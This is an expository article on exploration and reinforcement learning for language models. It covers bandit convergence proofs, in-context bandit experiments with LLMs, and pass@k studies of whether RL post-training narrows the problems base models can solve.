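Chung and colleagues trace the problem to on-policy data, since a bad update changes what the learner samples next, which leads to more bad updates. They prove that the natural gradient finds the best arm, with any bounded baseline, if a separate rule chooses the arms and never lets an arm's probability fall too fast. Keeping a small fixed chance of trying each arm is enough, though an equal chance for each would be useless with $10^{500}$ arms.

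### Proofs that the best arm wins in the end

The ordinary softmax update, without the division, does not lock the learner into one arm. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) introduced the committal rate, which measures how fast the probability of all the other arms would shrink if a learner took the same arm forever. Under the natural gradient, this probability can shrink exponentially. Under the ordinary update, it shrinks no faster than $1/t$, because an arm's score rises less as its probability approaches 1. As in the last section, chances that shrink this slowly add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the learner eventually tries another arm.

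Mei and colleagues used this property to prove that the softmax learner's probability of taking the best arm goes to 1 almost surely if the step size is small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to every constant step size. The proof first shows that the learner must take at least two arms infinitely often. If the best arm were not among them, the average reward would eventually exceed that of the worst arm the learner keeps taking, so that arm's score would tend to fall. The best arm's score would stay finite, because it changes little while the learner is not taking that arm. The ratio of the worst recurring arm's probability to the best arm's would therefore stay bounded, but it would have to grow without bound for the learner to take the worst recurring arm infinitely often and the best arm only finitely often.

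So in this setting incomplete learning, as Banihashem and colleagues define it, has probability zero. This guarantee is much stronger than any that the greedy agents in the earlier sections have with two independent arms, but it does not bound how long the learner will take. *Small steps no more* includes simulations with four arms and a million rounds each. At step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs found the best arm quickly, but one run in ten at step size 100 and three in ten at 1,000 were still far from it at the end.

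A single update can cause such a delay. Suppose two arms start at 50% each, the step size is 100, and the learner first takes an arm that gives a reward of 0.5. That arm's score rises by 25 and the other's falls by 25, which leaves the other arm with a probability of about 2 in $10^{22}$. By the theorem, the learner will eventually take the other arm again, but the wait would be longer than any computer lasts.

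Both proofs also assume that no two arms have the same average reward. Maths problems break this assumption, because a verifier gives every correct solution the same reward. Mei and colleagues expect that the learner will still reach a best arm, but they point out that the average update is self-reinforcing. If two solutions are equally good, the more probable one keeps gaining probability until it displaces the other. This doesn't lower the reward, since both are correct, but it leaves the model with fewer ways of solving the problem, and some of the lost ones might have been useful elsewhere.

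### Coverage

How long training takes depends on how much probability the model gives to good answers, which theorists call its coverage. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure coverage by $C$, the average number of samples needed to get one of the best answers. Drawing $N$ answers from the base model and keeping the one with the highest reward fails to give a best answer with probability at most $C/N$. The average can be misleading because a few hard problems can account for nearly all of it. For example, if a model needs two attempts on average for 99% of problems and a hundred million for the remaining 1%, $C$ is about a million.

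Huang and colleagues prove that a model can train slowly even if it has good coverage at the start. They construct a problem with a single prompt on which the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce the best answer. The average reward rises at every training step, but before the model gets within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward, the best answer becomes exponentially rare in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Recovering from there takes exponentially many steps. The proof uses exact averages and gives each answer its own score, so neither sampling noise nor interference between answers causes the slowdown.

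The softmax update shows how such a decline can begin. Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 1/6, a second has reward 0.9 and probability 1/2, and a great many answers with reward 0 share the remaining probability. The average reward is 0.62. Per unit of step size, the best answer's score rises by $\tfrac16\times0.38=0.06$ and the second's by $\tfrac12\times0.28=0.14$. The second answer's score rises more because that answer is more common, and its probability grows while those of the best answer and the worthless ones fall.

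Penalising drift from the base model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be very weak for the model to get within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward, and by the time it has a noticeable effect, the best answer is already exponentially rare. Huang and colleagues propose using a strong penalty and periodically replacing the base model in it with the latest version of the model. In Bayesian terms, each posterior becomes the next prior. If every round reached its optimum exactly, the model's probability of giving answer $y$ after $t$ rounds would be proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{t r(y)/\beta}$, so the best answer would become more likely in every round. With $\beta=1$, a correct answer that starts with a probability of one in a hundred million would reach even odds after 19 rounds.

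The model has to estimate each round's optimum from samples, so answers that the base model rarely gives again take many samples to learn. Huang and colleagues show that, for simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with such resets, the total number of samples and steps needed grows in proportion to $C$, and no longer exponentially. They prove this for models in which only the last layer learns and the reward is a linear function of fixed features. The result guarantees that training uses most of what the base model can already do, but an answer that the base model almost never gives is still almost impossible to learn.

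### How much a better algorithm could help

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the answers an algorithm generates separately from the answers it scores, whereas the usual training loop scores every answer it generates. The distinction matters when scoring relies on a slow proof checker or a human judge, because it may then take far longer than generating. They define coverage as the largest factor by which the penalised optimum $p^{*}$ raises the probability of any answer. They prove that, for some problems, any algorithm must generate at least about that many answers unless it scores a constant fraction of all possible answers. Coverage is at most $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards, so the penalty limits both how many answers the search must generate and how much it can gain.

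In the proof, a single valuable answer is hidden among a huge number of others. The algorithm may sample from the base model or from any adjusted version of it. An adjusted version is unlikely to produce the hidden answer unless the adjustment already points almost exactly towards it. The algorithm must therefore try exponentially many adjustments or keep sampling from the base model until the answer appears.

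The SpannerSampling algorithm can greatly reduce the number of scores needed. It generates many answers from the base model but scores one only when its features differ enough from those of answers already scored. The number of scores then depends on the number of features, not on how rare the good answers are. Online DPO, a standard method that scores whatever the current model produces, can need as many scores as the coverage factor. Even a well-designed algorithm still has to generate the rare answer at least once.

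Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, reach a similar conclusion for models that write an answer one token at a time, where each prompt has exactly one correct answer. On prompts where the base model gives that answer probability $\alpha$, a variant of the policy gradient needs a number of scores that grows like $1/\alpha$, and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. On prompts where the base model does no better than guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. More pretraining does not remove this barrier in their worst case, because unless the base model has seen enough examples to make few errors, its chance of a correct answer on a share of prompts is no better than a random guess.

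Feedback on partial answers removes the barrier. Suppose an answer has 20 steps with ten options each. A learner that is told only whether the whole answer is right may face $10^{20}$ possibilities. If it is told after every step whether its answer is correct so far, it needs to try at most ten options per step, or 200 in all. Scores for partial answers, known as process rewards, are harder to obtain because someone has to judge unfinished reasoning. Foster and colleagues likewise find that, under an extra assumption about the model, exploring step by step can replace the coverage of whole answers with the much better coverage of single steps.

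These lower bounds describe the worst case, and real base models may be far from it. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that pretraining a model to predict the next token also improves its coverage, sometimes faster than it improves the predictions themselves. However, the model inherits coverage from its training text, so this result gives less reason for optimism about answers unlike anything people have written.

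### Comparison with a greedy Bayesian

A language model in training resembles a greedy Bayesian agent because it learns only from the answers it samples and its objective does not reward gathering information. But a greedy agent never chooses an arm that looks even slightly worse, whereas a model that gives two methods probabilities of 60% and 40% still uses the second in two answers out of five. The model also does not abandon a method after one failure, whereas a greedy agent can. The two-armed theorems on greedy agents therefore do not apply directly to language models.

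Thompson sampling also acts at random, so it resembles the language model more closely than a greedy agent does, and the wait for an unlikely option is calculated the same way for both. But Thompson sampling explores an option because it may be the best, and stops once the evidence rules that out. The model's probability for an answer does not reflect how much evidence lies behind it, so an answer that has failed a thousand times may be as probable as one the model has never tried.

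The word "prior" also means something different here. The base model's probabilities reflect which continuations are likely given its training text, not beliefs about what reward an answer will get, so a brilliant solution may have a low probability because few people write that way. The posterior formula gives the best policy for someone who already knows the reward of every answer. It does not describe how the model learns from data, and training moves toward that policy but may never reach it. A decoy has no exact counterpart in this setting, since the model need not hold any false belief about an answer it never gives.

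When the verifier is exact, a single correct answer proves that the problem can be solved that way, whereas the diner needs many meals to judge a kitchen. Bad luck can keep the model from sampling a correct answer, but it cannot make that answer look bad once the model has found it. However, the model learns less from failures than a Bayesian agent would. An agent that knew the answer was a whole number below 1,000 would rule out each wrong guess and be certain to find the answer within 1,000 attempts. A model that gives 16 wrong answers under GRPO gets no update and may give the same 16 again.

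Eating at the bistro never changes the diner's beliefs about the noodles, but in a softmax model, rewarding one answer lowers the probability of the others, including those the model has not sampled. Training can therefore make a good answer less likely without producing any evidence against it, as in the collapse that Huang and colleagues describe.

The most important difference may be that a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one problem can improve its performance on others. Suppose a hard problem takes four steps, and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. It solves the problem once in a hundred million attempts, so training on this problem alone would be hopeless. If training on easier problems that need the same steps raises each success rate to 10%, the model solves the hard one once in ten thousand attempts. At 50% per step, it succeeds one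 time in 16.

Shared weights can also do harm, because an update that helps on one prompt may lower the probability of a good answer to another. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a softmax learner whose arms share weights still reaches the best arm almost surely. In that proof the features connecting the arms are fixed, but training a whole network also changes the features.

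## Experiments that give language models bandit problems

A language model can also face a bandit problem after its training is over. A program describes the arms in a prompt, the model picks one, and the program adds the reward to the next prompt. The model's weights stay fixed, unlike those of the models in the last section, so it can learn about the arms only from the history in the prompt. This puts it in much the same position as the diner.

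Results from 2026 are mixed. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that even GPT-5 often committed to one of two options within a few rounds. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did as well as a standard bandit algorithm when the arms had meaningless names. The models in these tests are older or smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may do better.

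### The standard design

Several of these experiments build on *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024). Its main problem had five buttons, one of which paid off 60% of the time and the others 40%, and most runs lasted 100 rounds. The researchers wrote 32 versions of the prompt by combining five two-way choices. The arms were buttons or advertisements, and the prompt hinted at the need to explore or gave no hint. It gave the history as a full list or as a summary of how often each arm had been chosen and its average reward. The model answered with one arm or with a probability for each, and it either reasoned in writing first or answered directly.

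Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared the models with greedy choice, Thompson sampling and UCB, which stands for "upper confidence bound". In round $t$, UCB takes the arm with the highest score

$$\hat\mu_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. Suppose that after 50 rounds, arm A has succeeded in 60% of 40 tries and arm B in 40% of 10 tries. With $c=1$, A scores 0.91 and B scores 1.03, so UCB tries B again, whereas a greedy agent would stay with A. A neglected arm's score keeps rising with $t$, so UCB never abandons an arm for good.

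Total reward is a poor measure in short experiments. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than UCB over 100 rounds, even though it abandoned the best arm in half of its runs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted suffix failures, runs in which the agent never takes the best arm after a certain round, usually the halfway point. A suffix failure is the closest a finite run can come to showing incomplete learning, although the agent might have returned to the arm if the run had continued. They also recorded how often each agent took its least-used arm, because an agent can avoid suffix failures by never settling on an arm.

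### Results from 2024 and 2025

GPT-4 had suffix failures in 5 of 10 runs with the simplest prompt. Across 1,000 runs of each algorithm, the rate was 48% for greedy choice, 2% for UCB and 1% for Thompson sampling. Longer runs did not help GPT-4, which failed in over 60% of 20 runs of 500 rounds.

Only one GPT-4 set-up succeeded on this problem, the one that combined the hint to explore, the summarised history and written reasoning. It had suffix failures in 3% of 40 runs of 200 rounds, compared with 12% when the full list replaced the summary. Two other set-ups, which asked for probabilities, avoided suffix failures by spreading their choices fairly evenly over the buttons, but they earned much less. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4.

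GPT-4 failed about as often as a greedy agent but did not always choose greedily, so a high failure rate does not show that a model is greedy. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 took the button with the highest average in only 52% of rounds. With the summary but no hint or written reasoning, it took the highest-average button in 99% of rounds and had suffix failures in 6 of 10 runs.

One possible cause is that the model cannot work out which arm has done best. Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested this separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* by giving models a finished history for five buttons and asking for the best one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often chose wrongly, especially after long histories, but GPT-5-mini was always right. On harder problems, where the best choice depended on a description of the situation, even GPT-5.2 did worse than simple linear regression.

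Harris and Slivkins also found that models are good at suggesting what to try. For each of 943 users, Mistral-7B picked 10 films from a list of 1,682, and UCB then chose among those 10 for 1,000 rounds. The average total reward was 735, compared with 570 for 10 films picked at random. This kind of exploration draws on what the model learned about films in training and does not require it to retry an option that has given poor results.

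Models can also work out which arm a rule selects and then choose a different one. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 27B to write out UCB, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right arm 87% of the time. When they did, the model chose that arm only about 20% of the time, and about 60% of the time it chose the best arm among those it had already tried.

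Without such instructions, the smallest Gemma 2 model tried an average of 40% of the arms on 64 problems with 10 arms and 50 rounds, and the two larger models tried 65%. The models tried hardly any new arms after the first ten rounds. When they did not write out their reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the arms.

### Tests from 2026

Choi and colleagues asked models to pass arithmetic questions to one of two assistants, one of which was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The prompt included each assistant's record and a note that an assistant with few attempts might be underexplored. GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B each did 30 runs of 50 rounds. All three tended to use one assistant almost every time, and in many runs it was the worse one. In versions with other success rates, GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two, but it still often settled on one assistant early.

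Fifty rounds are too few to identify the better assistant reliably, because even after 25 questions to each, the worse one would have the better record about one time in five. But a model that settles on one assistant after a few rounds has far less evidence.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, used much larger samples, with 200 runs of 100 rounds per condition. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek had to answer with a single letter, X or Y, without reasoning. In one condition, both arms gave a reward a quarter of the time. At the least random sampling setting, the models chose the same arm at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. DeepSeek and Gemini switched arms after only 3% of failures. Staying with one arm did not lower their expected reward, since the arms were equally good.

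When one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, all three models chose the better arm in at least 95% of rounds at the same setting. This is not clear evidence of learning, because the models almost always started with X, which was the better arm. The experiment does not show whether they would have switched away from X if it had been the worse one.

Models also settle too early on search problems that are not bandits. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on finding the highest point on a hidden curve and the best node in a hidden tree, with 36 queries for each task. GPT-5 reached 85% of the maximum on the curve and 58% on the tree, while simple search programs reached 94% on both. Models did better when the researchers divided the same number of queries among several independent attempts. On these tasks, dividing the queries cannot help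 an agent that already searches optimally, but it gives several fresh starts to an agent that settles too early.

### The effect of names

Austin and colleagues gave models three arms that always paid 75, 50 and 25, so trying each arm once was enough to find the best. In one version the arms were fields on a farm. Their names were either random strings of characters or the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", which were sometimes correct and sometimes had "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table shows regret as a share of the largest possible regret, averaged over 10 runs. UCB, which ignores the names, had a regret of 0.15.

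| Model | Random names | Correct names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

When the names were swapped, Qwen and OLMo mostly kept choosing the field called "Highest", although it paid only 25 each time. Gemini was also misled when it had to recommend clothes. Its regret was 0.56 when the descriptions pointed to the wrong item.

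A misleading name has much the same effect as a prior that gives the truth too little weight. The models also explored much more when Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward, which made all the rewards negative but left the differences between the arms unchanged. A Bayesian agent that expected positive rewards would also explore more.

### What could cause the behaviour

These results do not establish that the models have priors, because other mechanisms can produce the same choices. Wang and colleagues fitted their data with a learning rule that keeps one number for each arm and no measure of uncertainty. The rule moves the chosen arm's number slightly towards each new reward and nearly always chooses the arm with the higher number, so an early success can keep it on one arm for a long time.

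A model may also keep choosing an arm because it is copying the choices in its history. Schmied and colleagues gave Gemma 2 models histories in which one arm appeared repeatedly. The smallest model then chose that arm up to 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, while the largest did so 14% of the time. The researchers attribute the copying to pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text. Copying could also explain why, in the experiment by Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B often stayed with an assistant that was right 10% of the time when the other was right 50% of the time.

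None of the tests of ready-made models compares the same model before and after reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether training on their own samples makes models settle on an action early. Better evidence comes from studies in which researchers trained models on bandit problems.

### Instructions and calculated scores

Telling a model to explore makes it explore more, but the instruction doesn't specify when to stop. Austin and colleagues found that a warning about misleading names slightly increased the number of arms tried, and that adding "Make sure to explore" increased it a lot. Both changes usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they were helpful. The size of the effect varied widely between models and tasks.

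More exact help worked better for Qwen2.5-7B. Choi and colleagues had it choose between two assistants that were right 60% and 40% of the time, and it mostly used the worse one in 50% of runs. With the UCB formula in the prompt, this fell to 23%. When a program calculated the scores and the model only had to choose, it fell to zero. For the Gemma 2 models, the most effective change was making them try every arm once at the start, which brought the largest one close to UCB's performance.

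### Fine-tuning on bandit problems

Schmied and colleagues also trained the smallest Gemma 2 model by reinforcement learning on its own choices and written reasoning. The share of arms it tried fell at first, but after 30,000 updates it had risen by 12% overall. An extra reward for trying a new arm raised the share from about 50% to 70%.

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a less reassuring effect in Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model in several ways on problems with five arms and 50 rounds, then tested each version in 64 runs of 300 rounds.

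| Agent | Average reward, first 50 rounds | Best arm's share of 300 rounds | Runs that never took the best arm after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 0.91 | 72% | 16 |
| UCB | 0.91 | 81% | 3 |
| Qwen before this training | 0.55 | 63% | 0 |
| Qwen trained on worked examples of UCB | 0.92 | 81% | 4 |
| Qwen rewarded with the arms' payoffs | 0.81 | 80% | 3 |
| Qwen rewarded for matching UCB's choice | 0.92 | 86% | 6 |

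All three kinds of training made the model take the best arm more often on average, but also made it abandon that arm in a few runs, which it had never done before training. The counts are small, so the difference between three runs and six may be chance. The two studies also started from different problems. Gemma tried too few arms, whereas Qwen avoided abandoning the best arm only because it kept spreading its choices widely. The length of the training runs may matter too, because greedy choice and UCB earned the same average reward over 50 rounds. Training on payoffs over that period therefore did little to favor UCB's way of choosing.

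Training a model on an expert algorithm's choices is a more direct way to teach it to explore. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned their smallest model on 32,000 runs of UCB, after which its regret was about the same as UCB's. But this skill may not carry over to other problems. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen on worked examples in which every reward was 0 or 1, it made arithmetic errors on problems with negative rewards and often didn't use the results of its own calculations.

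The version that Chen and colleagues rewarded for matching UCB learned a subtly different rule. In 98% of its written reasoning, it used the formula

$$\hat\mu_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln (n_a+1)}{n_a}},$$

which depends on how often the model has tried the arm itself and not on how many rounds have passed. Suppose that one arm has averaged 0.3 in two tries and the only other arm averages 1.0. With $c=0.5$, UCB returns to the first arm after about 150 rounds. Under the learned formula, that arm's score stays at 0.67 forever, so the model never tries it again. Chen and colleagues think the model learned this rule because UCB itself takes the arm with the highest average in most later rounds, so choosing greedily is an easy way to match it.

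## Measurements of what reinforcement learning adds to a base model

Most of the bandit experiments did not settle whether training a model on its own samples makes it lose good answers. More direct measurements compare language models before and after reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics problems. The trained model usually solves more problems with one attempt at each, but with hundreds of attempts the base model often catches up and sometimes overtakes it. This suggests that training made some correct answers rarer. Tests from 2026 confirm such losses in some models, but in the most careful of these tests they affect only a few per cent of problems.

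### Pass@k

The usual measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt has a chance of $1-(1-p)^k$ of solving it within $k$ attempts. Researchers do not know $p$, so they sample $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

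This is the fraction of all possible groups of $k$ out of the $n$ answers that include at least one correct answer. For example, if 3 of 128 answers are correct, pass@16 for that problem is 33%. The result for a whole test is the average over its problems.

Suppose a base model solves each problem in a test on 10% of attempts. After training, it solves half of the problems on 90% of attempts and never solves the others. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 45%, but its pass@k can never exceed 50%, and the base model overtakes it at seven attempts. Someone who looked only at pass@1 would miss that the model had lost the ability to solve half the problems. Pass@1 measures how much reward the model earns now. Pass@k for large $k$ indicates which problems it still has a realistic chance of solving, and so of learning from.

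### Crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many models. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that another group had trained with GRPO. The six problem sets ranged from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. They sampled 128 answers per problem on most sets and 1,024 on the AIME and AMC competitions.

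The trained models were ahead at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at $k=128$. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 2024 AIME problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Tests on programming and on problems with images gave similar results.

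Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. The loss also depends on the algorithm. Three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared left pass@256 on this test slightly above the base model's.

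Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every $k$. Its training data did not depend on its own choices, so it could learn from answers that it might never have sampled.

### Stricter tests in 2026

Some crossings may be due to chance. Estimates of pass@k for neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same answers, so an unlucky choice of problems can pull down a long stretch of the curve. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, therefore counts a crossing as real only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some $k$ and clearly behind at a larger one, with error margins that hold for the whole curve.

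At ordinary token limits, only one of nine public models met this standard, and only narrowly. It was the 7B Qwen model from the study by Yue and colleagues. The nine included three other models from that study, and the curves of all four crossed between $k=25$ and $k=74$ on Chen Yang's problems. The other three crossings may still be real, because the test can easily miss small losses. In one case it had only about a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the estimated size.

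The token limit strongly affected the comparison, because a response that runs out of tokens before giving an answer counts as wrong, and base models often ramble. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out on 31% of its attempts and its trained version, DeepScaleR, on 12%. On the same 1,000 problems, the two models' curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens, crossed inconclusively at 16,000, and crossed clearly at 32,000, so the tight limit had hidden the base model's advantage. A tight limit can also put trained models at a disadvantage. In programming tests with a limit of 2,000 tokens, two trained models ran out more often than their base model and did worse at every $k$.

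Chen Yang then tested four trained models at 32,000 tokens on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any in DeepScaleR's training data. The table gives each model's lead over its base model in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at $k=1$ | Lead at $k=128$ | Clear crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL 1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason 7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | No |
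| Skywork-OR1 7B | 3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The losses in the smaller models are real but much smaller than the nine points that Yue and colleagues reported for Minerva. The larger models may have lost less because of their size, but their training also differed.

To compare training methods, Chen Yang trained several versions of one 1.5B model and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the hard ones. Four GRPO versions began to solve fewer problems than the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 they solved 10 to 17 fewer, a gap small enough to be chance, although one version's deficit was statistically clear at fewer attempts. A version trained to imitate reference solutions gained about half as much as a typical GRPO version on a single attempt, but it never did worse than the base model and solved 24 more problems at 4,096.

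### What the gains consist of

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) covers 20 released models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and divides each model's change in pass@1 after reinforcement learning into three parts. "Finishing" is the effect of reaching an answer within the token limit more often. "Reliability" is the effect of being right more often once finished. "Reach" is the trained model's score on problems that the base model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the base model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight.

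At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, most of the improvement came from finishing more answers within the limit, and the base models closed most of that gap when they had more tokens. Where the base model already had enough tokens, training mainly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Solving problems that the base model had failed eight times added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Even that probably overstates what training adds, because a base model that fails eight times may still succeed with more attempts. Shan Yang checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only five remained in that group after more sampling and a reading of the solutions.

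Comparisons of individual solutions support the same conclusion. Shan Yang used language models to find the step that made a trained model's solution right where the base model's was wrong. In 26 cases with a clear decisive step, the base model had written the same step in another attempt. In 17 of them, it had also written the step in wrong attempts but had not carried it through.

Other work from 2026 also finds that short training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them within 64 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that starting a response with a cue such as "Alright" can recover much of the gain for Qwen3 without any training. On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning*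 (2026) finds that trained models have a substantial lead over base models at up to 64 attempts, but the lead narrows as the number of attempts approaches 256.

Shan Yang also trained an 8B model on physics problems that it almost never solved. Its success rate on a problem rose only after it had sampled a correct answer to that problem. This matches the theory of training a model on its own samples, although the experiment was small.

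### Problems gained and lost

A small change in pass@k can hide larger changes in which problems a model solves. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared trained models with their base models question by question. They allowed 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the test, and counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. The questions covered mathematics, science, programming, logic and general knowledge.

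| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of this turnover is chance, since a model that solves a question about once in 10,000 attempts may solve it in one test and fail in another. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and every model lost more questions than it gained. The models still kept at least 93% of the questions they could solve before.

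In Chen Yang's test on competition problems, the losses were concentrated in 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once but that DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed in all 128 attempts. Judging by their pass@128 scores, the two models gained only 12 and 11 problems respectively. Without those 33 problems, neither model's pass@k curve would cross the base model's.

On average, ProRL training improved the model's chances on hard problems, but it did worse on a small minority where it had settled on a wrong answer. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while the trained model solved one in 105 and the other in none. On the problems where it did worse, more than half of the trained model's responses gave the same wrong answer, and in about half the cases that answer had already been the base model's most common mistake.

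These losses can persist even with many attempts or long hints. In an earlier test of ProRL, the model had lost 22 problems, and it still failed on 13 of them after 4,352 attempts each. Chen Yang also gave the model the beginning of a correct solution to nine lost problems. The first 128 tokens never helped, and even the first 4,096 tokens, often nearly the whole solution, led to a correct answer only 17% of the time.

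Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, offers the explanation that GRPO gets no signal from a problem while every sampled answer is wrong, and that updates for other problems can meanwhile make its rare correct answer even rarer before the model ever samples it. That would be very close to incomplete learning as bandit theorists define it. But this cannot fully explain the loss in Chen Yang's test, because DeepScaleR had not trained on those 1,060 problems, so the loss must have come from what the model learned on other problems.

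Longer training on a fixed set of problems can reduce the range of problems a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed a 7B Qwen model through 20 passes over the same training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model also learned, mostly early in training, to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. A model can therefore learn to solve new problems even if its pass@256 falls.

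### Falling entropy

Training also makes a model's choices less varied. Entropy measures this variety. For choices with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

which is zero if the model always makes the same choice and $\ln m$ if it chooses evenly among $m$ options. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how entropy can fall to a very low level during training, which researchers call entropy collapse. The models in which it fell furthest were also the worst at judging how likely they were to be right.

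Ganqu Cui and colleagues proposed a simple formula for this trade in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). In training runs without any measures to keep entropy up, they fitted performance $R$ to the entropy of the model's token choices:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that depend on the model and the data. The quantity $e^H$ is roughly the number of options that the model is choosing among, so performance rises in a straight line as the options shrink. When no variety is left, $H$ is zero and performance can rise no further than $b-a$. As *PEAR* (2025) summarises their explanation, entropy falls because training strengthens choices that are both already likely and better than average.

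The formula does not describe every training run, and a model's token entropy can rise while its final answers become less varied. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question from ProRL and its base model. ProRL had higher token entropy (0.52 compared with 0.44) and higher accuracy, but the entropy of its final answers was lower (0.66 compared with 1.30). Chen Yang found a similar narrowing in the 1.5B models trained with GRPO, which gave about 4 different answers per problem, compared with 18 for their base model.

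Low entropy cannot fully explain the losses at large $k$. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model sample more randomly, until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but still fell short of the base model's at large $k$. More random sampling does little to raise the chance of producing a correct answer that training has made extremely rare.

### Longer training and tasks with several steps

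Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier studies stopped training too soon and used too narrow a range of problems. They trained a 1.5B model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. Their method includes periodic resets much like those Huang and colleagues recommend on theoretical grounds. They report that the trained model solved some problems that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts.

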